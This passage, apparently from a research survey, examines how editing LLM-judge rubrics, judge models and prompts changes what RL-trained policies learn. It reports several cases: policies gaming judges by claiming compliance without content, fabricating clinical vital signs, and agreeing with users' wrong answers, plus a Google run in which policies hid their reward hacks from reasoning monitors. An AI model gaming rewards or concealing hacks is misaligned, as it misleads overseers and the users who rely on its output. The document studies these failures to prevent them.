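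One experiment varied whether the judge wrote a critique and then a verdict, a verdict and then a critique, or only a verdict. Putting the verdict before the critique gave the best policy in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Compared with putting the critique first, the average gain was about 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the 3-billion-parameter judge, and almost nothing with the 20-billion-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes inaccurate critiques and then sticks to them in its verdict.

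Another change was to ask the judge about all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time. This saves a lot of compute but produced the better policy in only 6 of the 16 comparisons. It made the small judge more lenient, particularly on criteria near the beginning and middle of the list, and left more responses tied.

These experiments complicate the advice to test a prompt on labelled responses before training, because a team that chose the more accurate prompt would usually have ended up with the worse policy. With the larger judge, ratings from 0 to 10 agreed with the reference labels less often than true-or-false verdicts did in all four settings, yet the policies trained on ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. The reference labels came from a vote among three stronger models and may contain mistakes, but the pattern is consistent enough to justify a short training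 run before a team commits to an edit.

Zhang and colleagues changed the format and kept the criteria. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) compared policies trained with different rubrics and found a small difference. The average score was 53.54 with the original rubrics and 54.24 with rubrics adapted to the policy, compared with 52.05 for the untrained model. *QUBRIC* (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and changed the judge. Three judges produced policies of similar quality, but one rewarded longer answers, and its policy hit the length limit more often. Liu and colleagues found larger differences between judges, so a team that changes its judge and rubric together can't safely attribute the result to the rubric.

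The judge's threshold can also change what the policy should do. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trains policies under the same judge at several levels of strictness. The policy earns 1 if the judge accepts its answer, 0 if the judge rejects it and 0.5 for saying "I don't know". If the judge accepts an answer 60% of the time, answering earns 0.6 on average, which is more than the policy would get for saying "I don't know". If a stricter threshold cuts acceptance to 40%, the policy earns more by saying "I don't know", even if its answer is correct.

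### Two judges that differ only in a favourite animal

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained pairs of small policies under judges with different prompts, although their purpose was to study hidden influences. The policies wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and the two policies in each pair started from the same weights and received the same prompts, but their judges preferred different animals. In half of the experiments, the judge's system prompt said that it loved a particular animal, such as elephants, and thought about it constantly. In the other half, the judges got their preferences from fine-tuning instead. The lists could not contain the animals' names. After 80 training steps, the researchers measured which animal each policy preferred.

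Of 48 combinations of model, type of list, kind of judge and pair of animals, 17 showed a statistically reliable shift towards the judge's animal. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the shift disappeared. A sentence in the judge's prompt can therefore affect how a policy treats a subject that neither the task nor the responses mention.

The effects were small. A shift of 0.035 on the paper's scale changes the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7%. In four combinations with a reliable shift, the animal the policy named hardly ever changed. The reward was also unusual because it was the likelihood the judge assigned to each list, not a verdict or rating. The judge was normally the same base model as the policy, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer when it came from a different model family. An ordinary judge prompt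 may pass on less of the judge's preferences. But when they repeated the experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, those tendencies did appear in the policies' answers.

Their explanation applies to any edit. To a first approximation, one GRPO step changes a behaviour B by an amount proportional to

Σ A(c) · k(c)

where A(c) is the advantage of response c, and k(c) measures how much making c more likely would also increase B. An edit changes the advantages, so it changes B only if the responses that gain are the ones with high values of k. Suppose B is brevity. An edit that moves reward from one short answer to another equally short one will change many verdicts and leave brevity where it was. An edit about tone could make answers shorter if the friendlier responses in each group also happened to be the shorter ones.

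Kim and Choi found that when they replaced "You love" with "You hate" in the judge's prompt, its scores mostly kept the same pattern, because much of it came from the animal's name being in the prompt at all. In training, the shift towards the animal appeared in five of six combinations with "love", but also in three with "hate" and in two where the prompt mentioned the animal neutrally. Nobody has tested whether ordinary criteria behave this way, but a line such as "do not reward flattery" would be a sensible one to test.

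The study also shows why a developer should compare twins rather than only compare one policy before and after training. Both policies in a pair usually moved in the same direction for reasons unrelated to the animal, and the spread of this shared movement was 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the effect. Every combination with a reliable shift had at least 16 pairs of runs. By that standard, the single runs in the SALMON appendix could have missed a modest effect or produced one by chance.

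The obvious next experiment would combine the two designs by using Zhang and colleagues' realistic questions and judges to train twin policies with one criterion edited between them. *Living constitutions* (2026), which proposes revising AI constitutions continually, tested its process in a simulation and left the training runs for later because of the effort they require. But Kim and Choi trained at least 368 pairs of policies with fewer than 2 billion parameters each, so the effort doesn't rule out a small version of the test.

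## Experiments that revise the rubric during training

The twin-policy design keeps each criterion fixed throughout training. But developers often discover a fault in a rubric because a policy has started to exploit it, as when SALMON's policy learned to praise itself. Some recent systems therefore have a language model revise the rubric during training.

### What an edit does to a run in progress

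Rewards from before and after an edit to the judge prompt are not comparable. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) scored 4,096 responses with one judge, then regraded the suspicious ones with the same judge under a revised prompt. The average fell from 0.830 to 0.404. On a chart of training reward, this would look like a collapse, although the policy had not changed.

A small policy trained with rubric rewards on science questions learned to describe a good answer without giving one. When the task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, one response consisted only of claims that it presented the derivation, was factual and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks, but gave 0.648 to another policy's response that contained actual formulas.

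A keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first policy's responses. The revised prompt told the judge to give no credit for simply claiming correctness or compliance, and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. This lowered the first policy's average score to 0.422, and removing credit for missing or empty quotations lowered it to 0.404. The other policy's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the search had flagged just 1.7% of its responses, so its average could hardly have moved. The test therefore shows that the revised prompt catches empty claims, but it shows little about how often the prompt would mark down honest answers. The researchers didn't train a policy with the revised prompt.

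Reward curves are even harder to interpret when each prompt has its own rubric. In *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a system that revises such rubrics during training, the reward dipped around steps 100 and 200 of a 300-step run. A pass through the 9,000 prompts took about 94 steps, and a revised rubric applied only when its prompt came up again, so the dips may partly reflect stricter rubrics. The researchers had to compare the policy's answers with a fixed set of GPT-4.1 responses to see whether it was improving.

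Algorithms that use a trained model to estimate the expected reward also have to deal with the estimate lagging behind the edit. Suppose the estimate for the question about ice is 6 when a developer adds "be strict" and the scores fall to 7, 5, 3 and 1. The advantages relative to the old estimate are +1, −1, −3 and −5. Until the estimate catches up, training discourages the second-best answer, even though its score of 5 is above the new average of 4.

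GRPO calculates a new average for every group, so it has no such lag, and a uniform drop in scores cancels out. This works only if the judge uses the same version of the rubric for the whole group. If it scored two answers before the edit and two after, the change in strictness would look like a difference in quality.

The policy also keeps the habits that the earlier rubric rewarded, and editing the rubric can't correct them in groups where all responses still get the same score. In the run with the empty claims, all eight responses earned full credit in 41.2% of groups. A stricter prompt that gave all eight a zero would leave them tied.

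Wang and colleagues suspect that their policy learned to claim compliance before reinforcement learning, by imitating a teacher model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. When they removed that instruction in a separate run, the policy instead produced outlines that told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" without providing one. A search flagged 42.6% of these responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. A sentence in the judge prompt about claims of correctness might not have caught these outlines.

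### The revision loop

A full revision loop has five steps:

1. Train the policy for a while and save its responses.
2. Find responses on which the judge disagrees with a more trusted reference, such as human labels or a stronger model.
3. Have an editor, usually another language model, propose a change to the rubric.
4. Check the change on responses that the editor hasn't seen.
5. Resume training with the new rubric if it passes.

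*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) includes all five steps. It aims to fix what Fan and Yoon call vacuous credit, where a judge marks a criterion as met although the response lacks the required content. To measure this, they had GPT-5.5 delete the content that a criterion required from 1,000 responses and leave the general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Policies trained under these judges earned rising rewards while a panel of three stronger models rated them lower.

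MetaRubric's judge gives three scores for each criterion, and only the lowest counts: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Between stages of training, an editor may rewrite an ambiguous criterion, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The new text replaces the old only if it improves the judge's agreement with a reference panel on held-out responses by a set margin and a separate review finds that it preserves the original requirement.

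The weights also change, through a formula:

w = ω · exp(τ), where τ increases by η · (L − L̄) after each stage

Here ω is the starting weight, L is how often the policy fails that group of criteria, L̄ is the average failure rate across groups, and η sets the step size. Groups that the policy fails more often than average gain weight. Limits on τ stop a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one of the same kind. For example, if the smallest ratio between neighbouring priority levels is two, no weight can more than double or fall below half its starting value.

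For each prompt, CARE uses one trusted response, called an anchor, as a reference. GPT-4.1 was given the rubric and wrote the anchors, which two other models had to approve. At each step, an editor compares the policy's highest-scoring response with the anchor. If the policy's response exploits a criterion, the editor rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and any response that breaks the prohibition gets a reward of zero. Otherwise, the editor turns the most important difference in quality into a sharper criterion.

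One task was to write a sports broadcast script, but the original rubric only checked that the output was "a script", and the policy returned Python code. The anchor was a broadcast, so the editor detected the mismatch and added a rule excluding programming scripts.

In *AMARIS*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the rubric editor a memory of earlier training steps. A language model reports on each response, noting any signs of reward hacking or flaws in the rubric, and can consult the correct answer where there is one. The system stores these reports with summaries of each training step and records of earlier edits. Before deciding on an edit, the editor reads the last four summaries and searches the older material for similar problems. It can then add, delete, merge, split, reword or reweight criteria, or leave the rubric unchanged.

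| System | What the editor works from | What limits an edit |
|---|---|---|
| AMARIS | The current batch, recent summaries and records of past edits | Evidence from earlier edits; scoring uses a rubric at most one version old |
| CARE | The highest-scoring response and an anchor | One repair or one sharpening at a time, based on the comparison with the anchor |
| MetaRubric | The policy's responses and the initial rubric | A held-out test, a review against the original requirement, and bounds on the weights |

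According to Li and colleagues, the training method for DR Tulu, a model that answers research questions, creates new criteria by comparing all the responses to the same prompt. They object that this comparison has no reliable reference, so it can pick up incidental differences. They also say that systems of this kind only add criteria and cannot cleanly rewrite faulty ones, so contradictions build up.

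### Gains over a fixed rubric

The CARE experiments support the objection about references. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three tests of chat quality and instruction following. Online Rubrics, an earlier method, generates new criteria by comparing the current policy's responses with a reference policy's.

| Training method | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench (level) |
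|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 74.8 | 1.20 |
| Imitating the anchors | 1.3 | 82.2 | 2.73 |
| Fixed rubrics | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Online Rubrics | 3.2 | 79.0 | 2.78 |
| CARE, repairs only, no anchors | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |
| CARE, repairs only | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| CARE, full | 10.7 | 83.9 | 3.15 |

Full CARE did best on all three tests. But when the editor repaired rubrics without anchors, the policy did worse on two of them than with unedited rubrics. This may be because the editor made more mistakes about hacking without anchors. In an audit, human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of its decisions about hacking when it had anchors and 67.1% when it didn't. These mistakes can do a lot of harm because a mistaken prohibition removes the entire reward.

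In comparisons with the GPT-4.1 responses, the policy trained on fixed rubrics peaked at about step 100 and then got worse. CARE's policy kept improving and won 47% of comparisons by the end. Each prompt appeared only about three times in the run, so an edit to its rubric could affect the policy directly in perhaps two later appearances.

A revised rubric might help because it is better written or because it changes along with the policy. To distinguish these explanations, AMARIS and MetaRubric each trained a new policy with the final rubric fixed from the start. In the table, the AMARIS scores come from a version that uses one rubric for all prompts, and the MetaRubric scores come from 4-billion-parameter models. The first MetaRubric row is calculated from the drop in score when the researchers froze both the text and the weights.

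| Rubric used in training | AMARIS, GPQA-Diamond (science) | AMARIS, WritingBench | MetaRubric, HealthBench-Hard | MetaRubric, MMOral-OPG (dental X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial version, fixed | 38.9 | 57.1 | 9.9 | 22.0 |
| Final version, fixed | 40.9 | 59.9 | 9.0 | 21.8 |
| Revised during training | 41.2 | 60.3 | 13.0 | 26.4 |

In AMARIS, the final rubric by itself produced almost all of the gain. The remaining differences of 0.3 and 0.4 points are smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations of one trained model. In MetaRubric, however, the final rubric was no better than the initial one, and both did worse than ordinary GRPO with a static judge (10.6 and 23.2).

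Fan and Yoon conclude that the order of updates matters. This is plausible because their weights shift towards whatever the current policy gets wrong, so weights suited to a late policy could work badly for an early one. But they trained each configuration with only one seed, so chance could account for part of the result. Full MetaRubric still beat static-judge GRPO in all 21 comparisons across models and measures. On PubMedQA, a medical test with known answers, it scored 78.4%, compared with 72.4% for static-judge GRPO.

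If AMARIS is typical, a team can use one run to find a good rubric, review the text, and train the real policy on that fixed version, but if MetaRubric is typical, no single document describes what the policy learned from.

### Eight labelled notes and six new rubrics

Another option is to revise the rubric once, before the main training, using a few labels on carefully chosen responses. *How to post-train on a surrogate* tested this in October 2026 with a 4-billion-parameter model that writes clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. An 8-billion-parameter judge scored each note for completeness on nine items. One item was "Vital signs documented", which a note could satisfy with made-up numbers.

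In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note recorded a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other invented values, and the judge gave it 18 out of 18 points. Before training, only 1.6% of the model's notes had three or more invented vital signs, which the researchers call severe fabrication. At that rate, a sample of eight ordinary notes has about a 12% chance of including at least one such note.

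The researchers therefore chose notes by a method they call envelope sampling. They first trained a copy of the model against the faulty judge for 64 updates, so that it began to exploit the judge's errors. They then sampled notes from this copy, with a preference for those it considered unlikely. The reasoning rests on a bound:

shortfall ≤ (1 / 2β) · C · V

The shortfall is how far the trained policy scores below the best possible policy on the true reward minus the KL penalty, and β is the weight of that penalty. V is the variance of the remaining gap between the true reward and the revised judge's score, measured over responses like those that were labelled. C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under any policy that training might produce to its probability of being chosen for labelling. If a fault appears in one ordinary note in 64 but in half of the trained policy's notes,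 C is at least 32. Envelope sampling minimises the worst-case value of C, assuming the judge's scores aren't too far from the true reward.

A strong model, GPT-5.6 Terra, labelled eight notes, and another, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the labelled notes to rewrite the rubric. For comparison, the researchers did the same with eight ordinary notes. They then trained the original model on pairs of notes that each revised judge had ranked, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from existing pairs rather than from new responses generated during training. They repeated the whole process three times. GPT-5.6 Terra also graded the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

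| Training updates | Severe fabrication, rubric from ordinary notes | Severe fabrication, rubric from envelope notes | Quality, ordinary notes | Quality, envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Envelope notes clearly prevented harm. After 128 updates, the 95% interval for the difference in severe fabrication was about 5 to 41 percentage points. But envelope notes did little to improve note quality, which ended only 0.007 above the untrained model's. The two rubrics looked equally safe after 32 updates, so teams that test an edit with a short training run could miss a difference in safety.

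All six revised rubrics were complete rewrites, but the language models had instructions to write a full replacement and did not have to keep any original sentence. The result is therefore little evidence of how they edit without such instructions. Comparing the rewrites with each other is more useful. In the first repetition, both rubrics kept the same nine items and included an instruction to check the note against the transcript and a warning against invented findings, but they scored vital signs differently.

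If the conversation never mentioned vital signs, the rubric from ordinary notes would give an honest note 0 but might give 1 to a note with an invented blood pressure. The envelope rubric gave 0 to any fabricated set of numbers. After 64 updates in that repetition, 13 of 64 notes from the policy trained with the ordinary-note rubric had severe fabrication, compared with none from the policy trained with the envelope rubric.

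The size of a rubric edit is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Replacing the whole rubric did little to stop fabrication when the new version still allowed it. Changing the score for fabricated numbers from 1 to 0 would take only a one-line edit, but it could matter more than the rest of the rewrite.

### Fresh labels and new wording

Revising a rubric usually brings in new information, so the new wording may not account for all of the improvement. In the clinical study, the same editor wrote both revised rubrics from the same number of labels, and only the choice of notes differed. That choice mattered, because revising the rubric from ordinary notes barely helped. In the first repetition, 13 of 64 notes had severe fabrication after 64 updates with that rubric, compared with 15 in a control run with the original.

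The envelope method may not be essential. When the researchers labelled notes taken directly from the copy trained against the faulty judge, without favouring unlikely ones, severe fabrication appeared in 1 of 192 notes, compared with 4 for envelope sampling and 29 for ordinary notes. A team could probably get most of the benefit by briefly training a copy against its current judge and labelling the output. Favouring unlikely responses helped more in simulations where the judge overrated several kinds of bad response by different amounts, because the trained copy mostly produced the kind the judge overrated most.

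The same paper has an experiment in which labels helped without any change to the judge's prompt. A model answered trivia questions after the user suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The researchers then labelled some answers and replaced the judge's scores for them with correct ones. With 256 labels on ordinary answers, the error rate after optimisation was still 33.5%, but with 256 labels on answers chosen by envelope sampling, it was 2.1%. The researchers calculated these rates from a formula for the optimised policy and did not train one.

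New information isn't always enough, however. In AMARIS, revising the rubric without the memory of earlier steps raised scores by only 0.1 to 0.3 points over a fixed rubric, even though the editor still had fresh reports on the policy's responses. In CARE, a model trained to imitate the anchors did much worse on Arena-Hard than one trained with rubrics revised by comparison with the anchors.

In the clinical study, GPT-5.6 Terra produced the labels, and its prompt already told it never to reward invented vital signs and to count each one. The editor picked up that rule from the labels and wrote it into the judge's rubric. A developer who already suspected the problem could have put the rule in the judge prompt directly, and comparing the results with a policy trained that way would show what the eight labels added. Labels from people who had no particular fault in mind would be a harder test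 of whether the method can find unknown problems.

### Keeping the original aim

MetaRubric has the most direct protection against a gradual change of aim. Its review compares each revision with the initial rubric. If it compared each version only with the previous one, small, acceptable changes could add up to a different requirement. This protection matters because the editor revised many criteria during training: 45.2% for HealthBench, 29.8% for PubMedQA and 60.6% for the dental task. The average criterion grew by four to six words.

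But the review doesn't cover changes to the weights, which take effect even when the system rejects the new wording. These changes also alter the objective, because they can shift the balance between criteria even if each criterion keeps its meaning. In one illustration, the reward for using evidence fell from 6 points to 5, while the penalty for overstatement rose from 6 to 8.

CARE deliberately adds requirements. For a question about music and plant growth, its editor replaced a requirement for "detailed examples and specific studies" with one for at least two named studies or experiments, although the user hadn't asked for two. The new requirement is easier to check and probably makes good answers better, but it also gives a small model without a search tool an incentive to invent studies.

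In the clinical study, the researchers changed the aim themselves. The original rubric measured "documentation completeness", but they instructed the editor to write one that rewarded "grounded, clinically useful notes". The policy trained with the rubric from ordinary notes scored 0.875 on completeness, against 0.852 for the policy trained with the envelope rubric, but it also fabricated more. An automatic check based on the original aim would therefore have favoured the policy with more fabrication.

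AMARIS lets the editor delete criteria and raise standards once the policy has mastered the easier ones, so the final rubric may have little in common with the first. The editor is still told the overall training goal, and scores rose on benchmarks it did not control. Those scores are good evidence for the abilities the benchmarks test, but they can't show whether the rubric has lost a criterion about something else, such as tone.

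People could read more of these revisions if the systems made them less often. By default, AMARIS can revise its shared rubric at each of 400 steps. When the researchers allowed revisions only every eight steps, a run could produce at most about 50 versions, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 40.9% instead of 41.1%.

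## Reports of objectives that moved unnoticed

Objective drift is a change in what training rewards that nobody decided on or noticed when it happened. It differs from a rubric revision during training, where the team knows that the reward has changed. In 2026, OpenAI and Google both described rewards with unwanted side effects. Other research shows how a reward can change while the judge prompt stays the same.

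### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. The company began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors and seemed harmless, so nobody was especially alarmed.

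GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase a few months later, and this time staff found where it was concentrated. "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The instructions for this personality called for "playful use of language" and described the world as complex and strange, which partly explains the habit. The published parts of those instructions don't mention any creatures.

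Staff then examined the rewards. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the outputs that contained either word.

Comparing outputs for the same task was a good test because GRPO compares responses in the same way. OpenAI doesn't name its algorithm or say how large the score difference was, but GRPO can magnify even a small difference.

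The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same relative proportion without those instructions as with them. This fits Kim and Choi's finding that a reward can change a policy's behaviour on subjects outside the training task. The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, because some of those examples came from earlier models that already had the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The staff also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but judged most mentions of frogs legitimate.

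OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex forbidding talk of such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Removing a bad reward doesn't remove the habit from a model that has already learned it.

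OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a prompted judge, a trained reward model or something else. It also doesn't report that anyone edited the reward, which may have favoured creatures from the start. The case therefore can't show that editing a judge prompt causes drift, or that judges are more prone to it than reward models. It does show that a reward for one style can favour something else for months before its developer finds out, and that the resulting behaviour can reach users who never chose that style. A prompted judge could plausibly make the same mistake, since a broad criterion like "playful" leaves a lot to the judge's interpretation.

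### Training on written reasoning at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small existing training run that the company analysed to estimate the effect of training that puts pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the findings in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They concern reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended.

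During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A team that looked only at the model's reasoning might have thought that hacking was becoming rarer. Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, about 11 of them silently. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as the associated features, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. The model would then have mentioned about 80 hacks, down from 89. This calculation is rough because the features are only a sign of hacking, but it suggests that the model was mentioning its hacks less often rather than hacking less.

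Google also did a comparable run with the reasoning hidden. The model in that run mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that pressure on visible reasoning caused the silence about hacks in the first run. The first run was small and not part of any production model's training, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

The passage Cheng quotes doesn't identify the kind of grader, which may have been a prompted judge, a trained reward model or a program. With a prompted judge, the pressure could arise without any change to the criteria. The effect of "Penalise shortcuts" depends on whether the judge receives the reasoning or only the final answer, and the software that assembles the prompt controls this. Someone who reviewed only the criteria wouldn't see the difference.

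In the Indian-language project described earlier, hiding the policy's reasoning from the reward model let the length of that reasoning drift. A developer has to choose between leaving the reasoning out of the reward and including it, which may train the policy to disguise its reasoning.

### People who change their criteria as they grade

A criterion can also move because its author changes their mind. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners build automatic graders with a tool called EvalGen. Most worked on a prompt that extracts the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen used the marks to choose between candidate graders, which were either Python functions or judge prompts.

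The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their criteria, an effect Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

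The same words could also mean different things to different people. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One took this to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same grader, which checked for the hashtag character and so suited only one of them. Two such people working on the same reward could approve the same line of a judge prompt and still disagree about the objective.

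Changing "all" to "most" in a judge prompt may correct a standard that was too strict, or it may lower a reasonable standard that the model can't meet. The difference matters more in reinforcement learning, because the policy's outputs keep changing. If a team loosens a criterion whenever the policy falls short of it, the policy's behavior will end up determining the objective, even if each edit looks sensible.

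However, the study also gives a good reason to make criteria easy to edit. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria and found this very useful. One discovered rules that were missing from the original prompt. Another participant, who hadn't started this way, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because people changed them in response to the particular outputs they saw. But the sessions lasted between 45 and 75 minutes, which left little time for repeated revision. The researchers also didn't train a policy, so the study doesn't show how these changing standards would affect a model trained on them.

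Criteria drift, a change in how developers interpret their grading criteria, becomes objective drift when nobody treats the new interpretation as a decision. This can happen without an edit to the judge prompt, if a developer starts reading an old criterion differently and checks the judge's verdicts against the new reading. It can also happen through an edit that looks like a clarification.

### Judges that write criteria after reading the answer

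Some judges write their own criteria for each prompt, so the developer's text only tells them how to do it. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that a judge that reads an answer before writing its criteria tends to choose criteria that suit that answer. The paper calls this principle drift. The policy learns to exploit it with flashy or evasive answers.

The question about why ice floats shows how this could affect training. Suppose the judge reads the one-sentence answer, decides that a good explanation is concise, and gives it a 9. It then reads the page about icebergs, decides that a good explanation is thorough, and also gives it a 9. Each score seems reasonable under its own criterion, but the two answers are now tied. If some answers are more likely than others to lead the judge to a criterion that favors them, the policy will learn to write those.

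The paper's remedy is to have the judge write its criteria from the question alone and score the answers afterwards. The resulting system, IP-GRM, separates two steps:

1. P(P | Q): generate the principles P from the question Q.
2. P(J, r | Q, P, R): write the judgement J and the reward r, given the question, the principles and the response R.

The first step has no access to the response, so the principles carry no information about it beyond what the question provides (in the project's notation, I(P; R | Q) = 0). The system also stores the principles and reuses them for every response in a GRPO group, which saves compute and, more importantly, holds them all to the same standard. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* reports that policies trained this way were more stable and harder to fool, and wrote better answers in creative writing, safety and reasoning tasks.

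Writing the criteria first keeps them independent of the answer but doesn't make them good. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that principles language models had written themselves barely improved their judgements, while principles filtered to keep only those that had led to correct verdicts helped significantly. That filter needs the right answers, which a developer doesn't have for most open-ended prompts, but the result suggests that some human review of the principles would be worth the effort.

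Other recent judges still write their criteria after reading the answers. The judge in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reads two responses, proposes a rubric and labels each criterion with the response it favours. The same rubric applies to both responses, so the judge can't credit one for brevity and the other for length without visibly contradicting itself. It could still pick a winner first and then choose criteria that support it. The instruction to phrase each criterion abstractly, without naming either response, wouldn't prevent that.

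Criteria drift and principle drift have conflicting implications for when to write criteria. People write better criteria after seeing real outputs, but criteria written to fit an output are a poor test of it. A reasonable compromise is to study outputs from an earlier run, settle the criteria, and keep them fixed while the judge scores the next group.

### A new judge under an old prompt

In August 2026, a developer asked on Google's forum, *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* The developer used the model to score short audio clips and had begun to get less consistent results, despite not changing any settings since April. The developer also asked for a model name that would always refer to the same version. The post doesn't prove that Google changed the model, but someone who uses a hosted model as a judge has few ways to find out whether it has changed.

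Replacing the judge model, even deliberately, can change the reward more than editing the prompt. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared model versions as reviewers of the same research papers. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of papers and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. When the prompt also said that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that ratings should reflect this, they accepted 92% and 12%, respectively. Across all the changes to the prompt and the surrounding software, the acceptance rate of any one model moved by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

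*Rubrics Carry the Standard* concluded the opposite, that the rubric matters more than the judge. The two results are probably compatible. The peer-review study changed how strictly the judge should rate and which software ran it, but didn't give it substantially different criteria. The study also covered only 24 papers.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes a uniform change in a judge's strictness, which would not matter under GRPO, from two more harmful effects: a change in how the judge ranks responses and a loss of its ability to tell them apart. The study replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a judge of research proposals. The new version gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the old top 30% dropped out. A random selection would have dropped about 70% of them, so the new version was not much better than chance at picking the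 same proposals. Many of the changes probably came from ties.

In reinforcement learning, this kind of judge would waste much of the run. If each response independently had a 93% chance of getting the common score, all the responses in a group of eight would get it 56% of the time. Those groups would give the policy no signal, though the reward chart might look steady. The share of such groups could be higher in practice, because responses to the same prompt from one policy tend to be more alike than proposals by different people.

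*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested whether such changes would escape notice. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted "silent drift", in which a new version grades essays more harshly or leniently but agrees with human graders as well as before. Strictness changed in all five updates tested, but the prediction failed because agreement with people also clearly changed in four. The table gives 90% intervals for the change in agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

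| Judge update | Change in agreement with human graders |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama | −0.013 to +0.030 |

A team that rescored a set of human-graded essays after each update would probably have detected most of these changes. The version number would not have revealed them, since agreement rose after one Sonnet update and fell by more after the next. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also found that newer or larger judges weren't reliably better. Among Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion brought a robust gain, and no step between successive MiniMax releases did.

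The essay study used hosted models whose names can point to new versions, so some of the changes may have come from the provider's software rather than from new weights. The Mistral comparison avoids this problem because the weights are public. A team can do the same by running an open-weight judge on its own machines.

The reward curve alone can't show whether the policy changed or the judge changed during a run. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies this problem by changing a judge in two ways. One change replaces the model with a smaller one, and the other keeps the model but tells it to be strict and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Either change could make it look as if the policy was getting worse.

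*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* points out that developers often treat small prompt edits as "non-functional" tidying, although changing a judge prompt can shift the conclusions of an evaluation. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that rubric edits can pass validation on one dataset and still shift verdicts in another domain.

### Whether trained reward models do better

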